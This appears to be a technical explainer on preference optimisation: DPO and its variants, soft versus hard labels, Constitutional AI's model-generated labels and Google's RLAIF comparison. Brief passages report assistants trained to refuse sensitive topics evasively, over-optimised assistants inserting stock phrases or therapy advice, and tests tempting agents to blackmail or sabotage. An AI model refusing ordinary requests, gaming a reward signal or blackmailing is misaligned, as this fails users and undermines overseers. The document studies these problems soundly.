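# Using AI feedback in place of human votes in preference optimisation

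## Preference pairs, soft targets and the cost of human votes

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers show a person two responses to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and adjust the resulting SFT model to produce responses of the preferred kind more often. The wider field is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, many developers now have an AI model do the comparing, a practice called AI feedback.

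Replacing a human annotator with an AI labeller, a language model that compares or scores responses, is fairly simple when each comparison gets a single label. It is harder when many people vote on the same comparison and the training method uses the split. Votes of 9 to 1 and 6 to 5 have the same winner but show preferences of very different strength. An AI labeller does not produce a vote count, so developers have to compute a substitute.

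### From comparisons to probabilities

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses, one of which a labeller marks as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Comparisons like this are popular because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. However, the preferred response may still be poor, because the label only ranks it above the other.

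To turn comparisons into something a training method can use, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward score r, and the chance that a person prefers the first response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, a lead of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a lead of 4.6 gives 0.99. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the probability, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out.

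*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines this probability as the chance that a person drawn at random prefers the first response. A value of 0.9 means that nine people in ten prefer it, not that any one of them is 90% sure. The probability is therefore a vote share, and a finite set of votes is a sample from it.

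### Training on pairs directly

The older form of RLHF has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts the scores, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's expected reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the penalised problem. The best model π* multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response y to a prompt x by a factor that grows with its reward:

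π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so Z cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the reward margin of the model π in training:

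m = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_SFT(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_SFT(y₂|x)]

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the first response and away from the second. It starts at 0. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the first response and halved that of the second, m is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

DPO puts m where the Bradley–Terry model has the difference in rewards. If the first response won, the loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and training lowers it by raising m. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it matched or beat RLHF with a reward model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later comparisons have tended to put reinforcement learning slightly ahead. But DPO is much cheaper to run, and developers of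 many leading open models have used it.

### Where the margin stops

The loss −log σ(m) belongs to a hard label, which names one response as the winner and gives it a target probability of 1. A soft target is a probability p between 0 and 1 that the first response is preferred. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use the general form of the loss, which has room for either:

L(m) = −[p log σ(m) + (1 − p) log σ(−m)]

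Each training step moves m in the direction that lowers L, with a force equal to minus the derivative of L. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log σ(−m) is −σ(m). Weighting the first by p and the second by 1 − p gives p(1 − σ(m)) − (1 − p)σ(m). The two products pσ(m) cancel, and the push on the margin comes out as

push = p − σ(m)

This is the target probability minus the probability the model currently implies. The push is zero when σ(m) = p, or equivalently when m = log(p/(1 − p)), and training moves the margin toward that value from either side.

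For p = 0.9 the stopping point is log 9, or about 2.20. For p = 0.52 it is log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. A hard label has no stopping point, because the push, 1 − σ(m), shrinks as the margin m grows but stays positive for every finite m.

| Margin m | Implied probability σ(m) | Push, hard label (p = 1) | Push, p = 0.9 | Push, p = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.52 | +0.48 | +0.38 | 0 |
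| 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | +0.17 | −0.21 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.46 |

Because m contains the factor β, the difference between 2.20 and 0.08 corresponds to a much larger difference in the model's odds. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2.20 means that training has multiplied the odds of the first response against the second by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. This is plausible for responses of several hundred tokens, whose log-probabilities add up token by token. A margin of 0.08 multiplies the odds by about 2.2. So on a pair that splits people almost evenly, a soft target changes the model very little, while a hard label changes it as much as on a pair that everyone agrees about.

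The stopping point is exact only for a pair trained in isolation. In a real model, all pairs share the same parameters, so updates from other pairs also change m. The loss also controls only the difference between the two responses. Lambert describes a common pattern in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses, the loser's by more, and the freed probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

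Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that at the optimum for a hard label, the losing response has a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the model near the SFT model has no effect. They add that small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three voters will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with only one voter the result is always unanimous. They argue that ordinary RLHF partly escapes the problem because a reward model in practice never quite fits the infinite rewards that such data imply. Developers stop DPO long before the optimum, and Cho and colleagues give the runaway margin as one reason why DPO so often needs early stopping.

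Hard labels are harmless when many people label the same pair and each label goes into the training data as a separate example. If 90 out of a hundred people choose the first response and 10 choose the second, the pushes add up to 90(1 − σ(m)) − 10σ(m), which is zero at σ(m) = 0.9, just as with a single soft target of 0.9. m grows without limit when each pair has only one label, or when the minority's votes are discarded.

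### One margin, or one noise rate, for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (m − ½)², so that training pulls every winning response to a margin of ½ and no further. (Some papers give the target as 1/(2β), which is the equivalent value for the gap in log-ratios before multiplication by β.) In the simplest case, the SFT model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first. The DPO optimum then gives the first response a probability of 1 for any β. The IPO optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1, so the penalty works again. The supporting experiments use only three or four possible responses and no language model, but the mathematics does not depend on scale. However, IPO sets the same target margin of ½ whether the votes on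 a pair are almost tied or almost unanimous.

Conservative DPO is another way to keep the margin finite. It is based on the assumption that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, so it trains on the winner with weight 1 − ε and on the loser with weight ε. This is the general loss above with p = 1 − ε for every pair. With ε = 0.1, every margin stops growing at 2.20.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this smoothing biases the loss, and one can see why by averaging the pushes. Suppose the first response is truly better but 10% of labels are flipped at random. Plain DPO on such labels already behaves, on average, as if the target were 0.9. Conservative DPO smooths those same labels again and ends up at 0.82. Robust DPO, their alternative, goes the other way. Its loss subtracts the term for the reversed label where conservative DPO adds it, and then rescales:

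[(1 − ε)·(loss for the label as given) − ε·(loss for the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

This gives the same push as a target of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1. For ε = 0.1, the target is 1.125. That makes no sense as a probability, but it overshoots 1 by the amount needed for the correct and flipped labels to average out to a clean target of 1. As a result, no single pair has a finite stopping point. As the margin grows, the push on a pair levels off at 0.125 instead of fading to zero.

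In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and flipped 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. The gap is large, but the test suits robust DPO unusually well because every label had the same chance of being wrong, as the theory assumes.

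The rate of disagreement varies from pair to pair. *ROPO* (2024) cites earlier studies to put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40% for both human and AI labellers, and it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. When people split 52 to 48 on a pair, 48% of honest labels go against the majority without anyone making a mistake, compared with 10% when they split 90 to 10. No single ε fits both pairs, yet the standard tools use a single value. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, describes one setting between 0 and 0.5 that serves both conservative and robust DPO. *RE-PO*, a paper on noisy feedback, criticises the usual methods more generally for treating all labels as equally reliable.

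Noisy labels also increase the number of pairs needed. According to the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, which holds for a simplified class of models, robust DPO at noise rate ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. That is nearly three times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

### What several votes add

With vote counts, each pair can have its own target. Cho and colleagues use two pairs of Reddit comments to illustrate the information lost with hard labels. The votes split 101 to 9 in one pair and 15 to 14 in the other, yet both pairs get the same hard label. The raw vote shares are 0.92 and 0.52, close to the two targets worked out above.

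The number of votes matters as well as the share. With n independent votes, the observed share typically differs from the true share p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For an evenly split pair, that is 0.16 with ten votes and 0.05 with a hundred. On a pair with a true share of 0.52, three voters will all agree about a quarter of the time, while ten voters will all agree about once in 500 pairs. A training method that used the observed share from three votes as p would therefore set p to 0 or 1 on many pairs that are almost evenly split, which brings back the runaway margin. For this reason, Cho and colleagues' formula for turning votes into targets pulls the targets towards one half when there are few votes.

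### Noise and bias

All of this assumes that the voters' errors are independent and lean in no particular direction. Such errors are noise, and they average out as votes are added. Adding votes does not reduce bias, which is error that the voters share.

Suppose 60% of a model's users would prefer the shorter of two responses, but the labellers favour length, so the shorter one gets only 50% of their votes. Its share of ten votes would vary widely around 0.50, while its share of a thousand would be almost exactly 0.50. The correct margin is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, but collecting more votes brings the estimated margin closer to 0.

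Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Human bias is low only by comparison. Human annotators also favour long answers, familiar formatting and responses that agree with them, and a paid workforce may not resemble the people who will use the model. But annotators differ from one another in ways that repeated runs of one AI model do not, so asking the same model the same question a thousand times mostly measures that model's preference more precisely.

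On a single pair, a biased AI label can be more accurate than the average of several human votes. If an AI labeller always reports 0.50 where the true share is 0.60, its error is 0.10. Unbiased human votes reach a typical error of 0.10 only at about 24 votes, since √(0.24/24) = 0.10. Bias matters more over a whole dataset, because a model in training learns patterns that recur across pairs. The errors in human votes vary from pair to pair and largely cancel, but if the AI labeller favours longer responses on every pair, the model learns to write at length.

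### What the labels cost

Developers accept that risk mainly because AI labels are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. At those prices, ten human votes on each of 10,000 pairs would cost at least $100,000. One AI label per pair would cost less than $100, and ten per pair less than $1,000. In the example above, the 24 human votes needed to match one AI label would cost $24 or more.

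Buying human data is harder than the price per label suggests. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as a smaller one. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor settle what the instructions mean. They also have to book work in popular subjects, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. The responses should come from the model in training or a closely related one, so votes on an old model's responses become less useful as the model changes. These difficulties help explain why public datasets with many careful votes per pair are rare.

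When developers first trained language models with RLHF, people were the only usable source of preference labels. Lambert says AI models became dependable judges only with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Since then, the cost of human labour has stayed roughly constant, while AI models have become better, and cheaper for the same quality. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expect to add human data as their operation grows. The leading companies still buy human preferences and regard them as a competitive advantage, but how they combine them with AI feedback is not public.

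A language model used as a labeller can supply the probability it gives to each answer, "A" or "B", as well as a winner. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used such probabilities as training targets in 2022.

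## Constitutional AI: soft, hard and clamped labels from a model

Constitutional AI trains a model to avoid harmful answers using a short list of written principles, the "constitution", in place of human judgements about harm. One reason Anthropic's researchers tried it was that their previous assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, because the crowdworkers labelling its responses had rewarded evasive answers. Fixing this with human labels would have meant rewriting the workers' instructions and collecting the labels again, whereas with an AI labeller the researchers could edit a principle and rerun the labelling. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness and took every harmlessness label from a model. People still wrote the principles and a handful of worked examples.

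The researchers first checked whether language models could judge harm well enough. They used 438 pairs of responses and chose the better response in each pair themselves. About half the pairs came from an earlier project, and models already got well over 90% of those right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Most of these concerned subtle harms, and in some the correct choice was a helpful and harmless answer over an evasive one. The researchers tested a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, along with language models that answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question. The language models improved with size, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would rival the reward model. Larger models also did clearly better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

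### From log-probabilities to a soft target

To produce the pairs, Bai and colleagues needed a model that already behaved fairly well. They had a helpful assistant criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses in line with the principles, then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten responses. This SFT model then wrote two responses to each prompt in a large set designed to provoke harmful answers.

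A separate pretrained language model labelled each pair of responses. Its input contained the conversation, one principle for choosing the less harmful response, and the two responses as options (A) and (B), and ended where the answer should come. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The input began with a few completed examples in the same format, because a purely pretrained model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions.

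The labeller does not need to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the researchers could read off the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". Suppose these are −0.9 and −2.3. The probabilities are then e^(−0.9) = 0.407 and e^(−2.3) = 0.100. They do not add up to 1, because the remaining 0.493 belongs to continuations that are neither answer. Dividing by their sum removes that remainder:

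p = 0.407 / (0.407 + 0.100) = 0.80

The soft target for this pair is 0.80 in favour of (A). It equals the logistic function of the gap between the log-probabilities, σ(−0.9 + 2.3) = σ(1.4) = 0.80, which is the form of the Bradley–Terry model. DPO did not exist yet, so Bai and colleagues used the targets to train a reward model, where the difference between two reward scores takes the place of the margin m. The loss on this pair is lowest when that difference is log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4, so the reward model learns to reproduce the labeller's gap in log-probability as a gap in reward.

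The target looks like a vote share but isn't calculated from votes, so a developer cannot tell from it how much evidence it represents.

The researchers labelled 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, one for each prompt. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had generated the other 140,335. People labelled the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so the AI labeller supplied about 57% of all the labels. At Lambert's price for human labels, having people label the harmlessness comparisons too would cost at least $180,000. The researchers trained one reward model on both sets, then used it in reinforcement learning to produce the final assistant.

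### Averaging over principles

For each comparison, the researchers drew one of 16 principles at random. Many are nearly identical but differ in emphasis. One is for picking the more family-friendly response, another is mainly about encouragement of illegal activity, and another includes Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi as role models. A few include warnings against sounding preachy or accusatory.

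Each pair gets one label under one principle, so the averaging happens in the reward model, which trains on many similar pairs. The gradients from those pairs cancel when the model's prediction equals the mean of their targets. If half the principles give about 0.9 for a certain kind of response and the other half give 0.5, the prediction settles near 0.7.

Bai and colleagues found that using 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust than using one throughout, though they give no figures. But if the labeller favours a certain tone under all 16 principles, the average will favour it too.

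### Soft labels without reasoning, clamped labels with it

When the labeller wrote no reasoning, soft targets worked much better than hard labels, which would have rounded the 0.80 above to 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so rounding them discarded accurate information.

The researchers also tried a labeller that reasoned step by step before answering. For this they switched from the pretrained model to a helpful assistant trained with RLHF, which wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the labeller then gave each option a probability close to 0 or 1. An assistant trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers then clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest endpoint. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly,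 and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60% for their main results.

This comparison of label types is often useful to know about, but it provides little evidence. The paper describes it in one paragraph, in a list of measures that seemed, on a qualitative reading, to give better and more varied responses. The switch to reasoning also changed the labeller, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the overconfidence came from the reasoning alone.

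Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They gave the same models the same comparisons with and without a request to explain first, and measured the spread of the probabilities over the possible answers. When the judge had to name the better of two responses, an even split would give a standard deviation of 0.5 and complete certainty would give 0. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models and AI judges, GPT-4o averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, went from 0.318 to 0.215. The spread was smaller with an explanation in every setting they report. But GPT-4o's 0.065 is also low, so most of its answers must have been close to certain even without reasoning, and leaving out the reasoning does not guarantee useful soft targets.

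### Why reasoning removes the strength of a preference

When a model reasons about a close pair before answering, the uncertainty lies in whether it will write an argument that favours (A) or one that favours (B). Once it has written the argument, its answer only has to agree with it. If 60% of the possible arguments favour (A), a single sample gives a target near 1 about 60% of the time and near 0 the rest of the time, but almost never a target of 0.6.

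Each reasoning sample is something like one vote from the labeller. Developers can recover the split by drawing several samples and averaging the probabilities. Bai and colleagues did this with five samples per question on their 438 test pairs and gained a little accuracy over a single sample. Doing the same for the training labels would have required more than 900,000 passages of reasoning, and they clamped the probabilities instead. Five samples would have given only a rough estimate of the split, with a typical error of √(0.25/5) = 0.22 on an evenly split pair.

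Clamping does not bring the lost information back. It limits the damage that false certainty can do. The stopping point log(p/(1 − p)) gives these limits on the reward gap:

| Labeller's probability for (A) | Hard label | Soft target | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | no limit | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | no limit | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
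| 0.999 | no limit | 6.91 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The 40–60% clamp keeps the winner but preserves differences in strength only between 0.4 and 0.6. A labeller that reasons first rarely gives a probability in that range, so nearly every target becomes 0.4 or 0.6. This is the same as conservative DPO's smoothing with an assumed error rate of 40% for every label.

Clamped labels still preserve some information about preference strength when averaged over many pairs. If the labeller's reasoning favours one kind of response in a fraction f of similar comparisons, the clamped targets average 0.4 + 0.2f. For f = 0.9 the average is 0.58 and the reward gap settles at about 0.32, while for f = 0.52 the gap is about 0.016. Unclamped labels would give gaps of about 2.20 and 0.08, so clamping keeps the order but makes the gaps five to seven times smaller. The clamp matters most at f = 1, where the labeller always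 reaches the same verdict, because it holds the gap at 0.41 when unclamped targets near 0 and 1 would allow a very large one.

The clamp probably made the assistant less extreme because it limited the differences in reward between responses. In reinforcement learning, larger differences push the model further from its starting point, and the labeller will often overwhelmingly favour one response when a prompt asks for help with an obvious crime. The clamp also let helpfulness count for more in the shared reward model, since the human helpfulness labels were not capped.

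Reasoning can still be worthwhile when the aim is to pick the right winner. When Wang and colleagues removed the explanation from Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, its accuracy at naming the response people preferred fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with human judgements. Removing it from GPT-4o had little effect: accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench and fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. When the judges instead scored each response, taking the probability-weighted average of the score worked better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen 3 4B resisted every bias tested better with its reasoning mode on. A developer who wants both a reliable winner and a graded target has to generate several reasoning samples per pair.

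### Calibration and the crowdworkers' verdict

A labeller is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among comparisons where it gives its preferred answer a probability of 80%, that answer should be correct about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter labeller was reasonably well calibrated on their own test questions. The researchers chose the correct answer in each pair themselves, so the result does not show whether a probability of 80% also means that 80% of people would agree.

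Crowdworkers tested the finished assistants by holding conversations in which two models each offered a response at every step, and choosing between the two responses. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models, and converted them into Elo scores. Elo, a rating system from chess, is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Only differences between scores matter, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

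At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained only on human labels. Labels made with reasoning produced a slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful assistant than labels made without it. One of the main aims was to avoid evasive answers, and the assistants trained on AI labels almost never gave them.

This does not show that AI labels are better than human labels in general. The crowdworkers who did the testing were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The workers who produced the older training labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels taught the comparison model to be evasive. The test workers also came from a different company. Part of the AI-trained assistant's lead therefore comes from better instructions,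 which human labellers could have followed too. A fairer test gives people and models the same task, as later work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) did.

A second measure partly avoids the problem of evasiveness. A model trained to predict harmfulness ratings from 0 to 4 scored 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The scores fell during training for the assistants with AI harmlessness labels and the one with human harmlessness labels, while the assistant trained only for helpfulness became more harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that the ratings used to train the scoring model may be poorly calibrated, because workers differ in how they use the scale.

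With too much training, the assistants answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether Asians can be trusted, one assistant told the user to consider therapy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people or machines optimise for it. If a labeller slightly prefers a comforting phrase in pair after pair, that is enough for reinforcement learning to add the phrase everywhere. To counter these problems, the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They also averaged over principles and avoided hard labels.

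### The constitution in Claude's training since 2022

Anthropic's first Claude assistant, released in 2023, used an updated set of the 2022 principles. Anthropic introduced the updated set in its post *Claude's Constitution*, which also points out that the method spares people from reading large amounts of disturbing material.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that list with a long document of the same name. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain that they generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing rules, because training on even a narrow rule can change a model's wider character. Their example, which resembles the therapy advice habit of 2022, is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it does not serve the user might learn that it cares more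 about protecting itself than about the user.

Anthropic still uses the new document to rank responses. According to its *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic does not explain in that source how it turns the rankings into training targets. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, but each pair would need an additional score or probability to record how strong the preference is.

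Ranking responses is now only one of several uses for a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on synthetic documents about the constitution, on conversations that demonstrate it, and on a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. For one dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, Claude reads the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it. The researchers tested the resulting models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to commit blackmail or sabotage. The models misbehaved about 1% of the time with the rewriting step and 19% without it. Here Claude uses the constitution to improve the text that the model learns to imitate, without comparing two responses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that models that were better aligned before reinforcement learning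 stayed better aligned throughout it.

Anthropic still uses a reward model for RLHF, and Kutasov and colleagues found a weakness in the one they had. They wanted to select good training examples from scenarios similar to the tests. When a prompted AI judge removed the examples in which the assistant misbehaved, training on the rest reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, and selecting by the reward model's score worked even less well. They believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on how an agent should behave in such situations. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's RLHF data for alignment came from ordinary chats without tools.

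## RLAIF: AI labels tested against human labels

The Constitutional AI experiments could not show whether AI labels are as good as human ones, because the people and the model worked from different instructions. In 2023, researchers at Google ran a fairer test, published as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). They trained two copies of the same small model with the same pipeline, one using human labels and the other using AI labels, and asked human raters to compare the results.

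The experiments covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from public datasets, with 92,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI and more than 40,000 training comparisons for each kind of dialogue from Anthropic. Google's PaLM 2 L labelled the same pairs, and the model being trained was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller member of the same family. PaLM 2 dates from 2023 and current models judge far better, so the individual scores are out of date, but the comparison between the two sources of labels is still useful.

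### From a prompt to a soft target

The labeller's prompt begins with a preamble that describes the task, sometimes followed by a few completed examples. The text and its two candidate responses come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=". For summaries, the researchers tried a one-line preamble and a long one that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as instructions for human annotators do. They then applied a softmax to the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", as Bai and colleagues had done with "(A)" and "(B)".

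For most prompts that asked for reasoning, the labeller first explained which response was better, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before measuring the two probabilities. The best prompt for summaries used the long preamble, asked for reasoning and gave no examples. The best prompt for harmlessness gave two examples without asking for reasoning, and asked which response was *more* harmful.

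Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, a flaw called position bias. To counter it, Lee and colleagues labelled every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Suppose the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.90 when summary A comes first and 0.60 when summary B comes first, which leaves 0.40 for A. The labeller picked the first position both times, and the averaged target for A is (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65. Training would push the margin towards log 9, or 2.20, using the first order alone, −0.41 using the second alone, and 0.62 using the average.

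Averaging the probabilities from the two orders cancels the direction of the position bias but pulls the target towards one half. Suppose that the labeller's log-odds are the sum of a real preference d for A and a bonus b for whichever response comes first. The two orders then give d + b = 2.20 and d − b = −0.41, so d is 0.90 and b is 1.30. Without position bias, the target would be σ(0.90) = 0.71, compared with the 0.65 that averaging produces. With the same preference and a bonus of 3, the average would be only 0.54. Under this assumption, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover 0.71 in both cases. A soft target near one half can therefore result from either a weak preference or a clear preference combined with a strong position bias.

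Position bias was larger in the smaller models. When the order of two summaries was swapped, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S for 21% and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In these cases, PaLM 2 L chose the first response 94% of the time, while PaLM 2 S chose the second 91% of the time and PaLM 2 XS 99%. A developer who used one fixed order for every pair would therefore get a different systematic error from each labeller.

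Some developers discard the pairs on which the two orders disagree. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a judge labelled 382 pairs in both orders and 307 were kept. Averaging would have put many of the other 75 near one half, where they push the margin only slightly, so discarding and averaging differ less than they seem to. But discarding also removes real near-ties, which are the pairs that a soft target handles best.

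### Training and the human verdict

Like Bai and colleagues, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the soft targets and then used it in reinforcement learning. In the evaluation, three raters ranked several models' responses to each of about 2,000 prompts, without ties. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the first model named. "Same-size" and "direct" refer to two variants explained below.

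| Comparison | Summarisation | Summarisation, length-controlled | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT | 68% | 59% | not tested |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% |

No difference between RLAIF and RLHF in the table's uncorrected columns is statistically significant. This rules out a large advantage for human labels on these tasks, though a test of this size could miss a gap of a few points. Both methods encouraged longer summaries to about the same degree, and much of their lead over the SFT model came from that extra length.

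For harmless dialogue, the raters judged each response separately, because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the RLAIF model did better. Its advantage is more puzzling because the reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human harmlessness labels slightly less well than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). Perhaps the annotators of the older dataset had a different idea of harm from the raters in the final test.

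The comparison also has a confound that matters for preference strength, because the AI labels were soft (probabilities) while the human labels were hard (only a winner). A tie between the pipelines might mean that AI labels are just as accurate, or that they are less accurate but compensate by recording how close each pair was. Lee and colleagues chose probabilities because they are easy to obtain and carry more information than a winner alone, but report no run with the AI labels rounded to 0 and 1. The RLHF pipeline also wasn't wholly human, since a language model helped select the final version of every trained model.

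A third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. After correction for length, neither the RLHF nor the RLAIF model improved meaningfully on the SFT model. Reddit is one of the few public sources with many votes per pair, so this result suggests that having more votes does not guarantee a useful training signal.

### Labeller size and agreement with people

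Lee and colleagues measured agreement by turning each soft label into a winner and checking it against the human label. For summaries, agreement rose steeply with the size of the labeller:

| Labeller | Agreement with human label | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

An earlier study estimated that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in this dataset. Comparing the AI labeller's 78% with that range favours the AI, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human annotator reported high confidence, while the human estimate covers the whole dataset, including near-ties. Agreement on dialogue was lower, at 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness with the best prompts.

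Prompting affected agreement with human labels less than model size did. Asking the model for its reasoning usually raised agreement by about a percentage point. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them reduced agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Small gains in agreement with human labels can matter after training. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on labels from PaLM 2 L, changing only the labelling prompt. The labels agreed with human ones 76.1% of the time for the first summariser and 78.0% for the second. Raters preferred the second summariser in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correction for length. With only two models, the link between agreement and quality could be a coincidence. Yet the reward model used to train the preferred summariser predicted human preferences less accurately than the other, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Agreement with people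 is a rough guide for choosing a labeller or a reward model.

The measure is even rougher for soft targets, because it ignores how strong each preference is. Two labellers that pick the same winners get the same score, even if one gives every winner a probability of 0.51 and the other gives 0.99, but training on their labels would produce very different models.

### Asking the same labeller again

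A labeller that writes its reasoning can judge the same pair many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and the results can be averaged. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries with 4 and 16 samples, and agreement with people fell in every setting. Agreement was 78.0% with a single explanation, written by always taking the most probable next token. Temperature sets the amount of randomness, and with 16 samples agreement was 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0.

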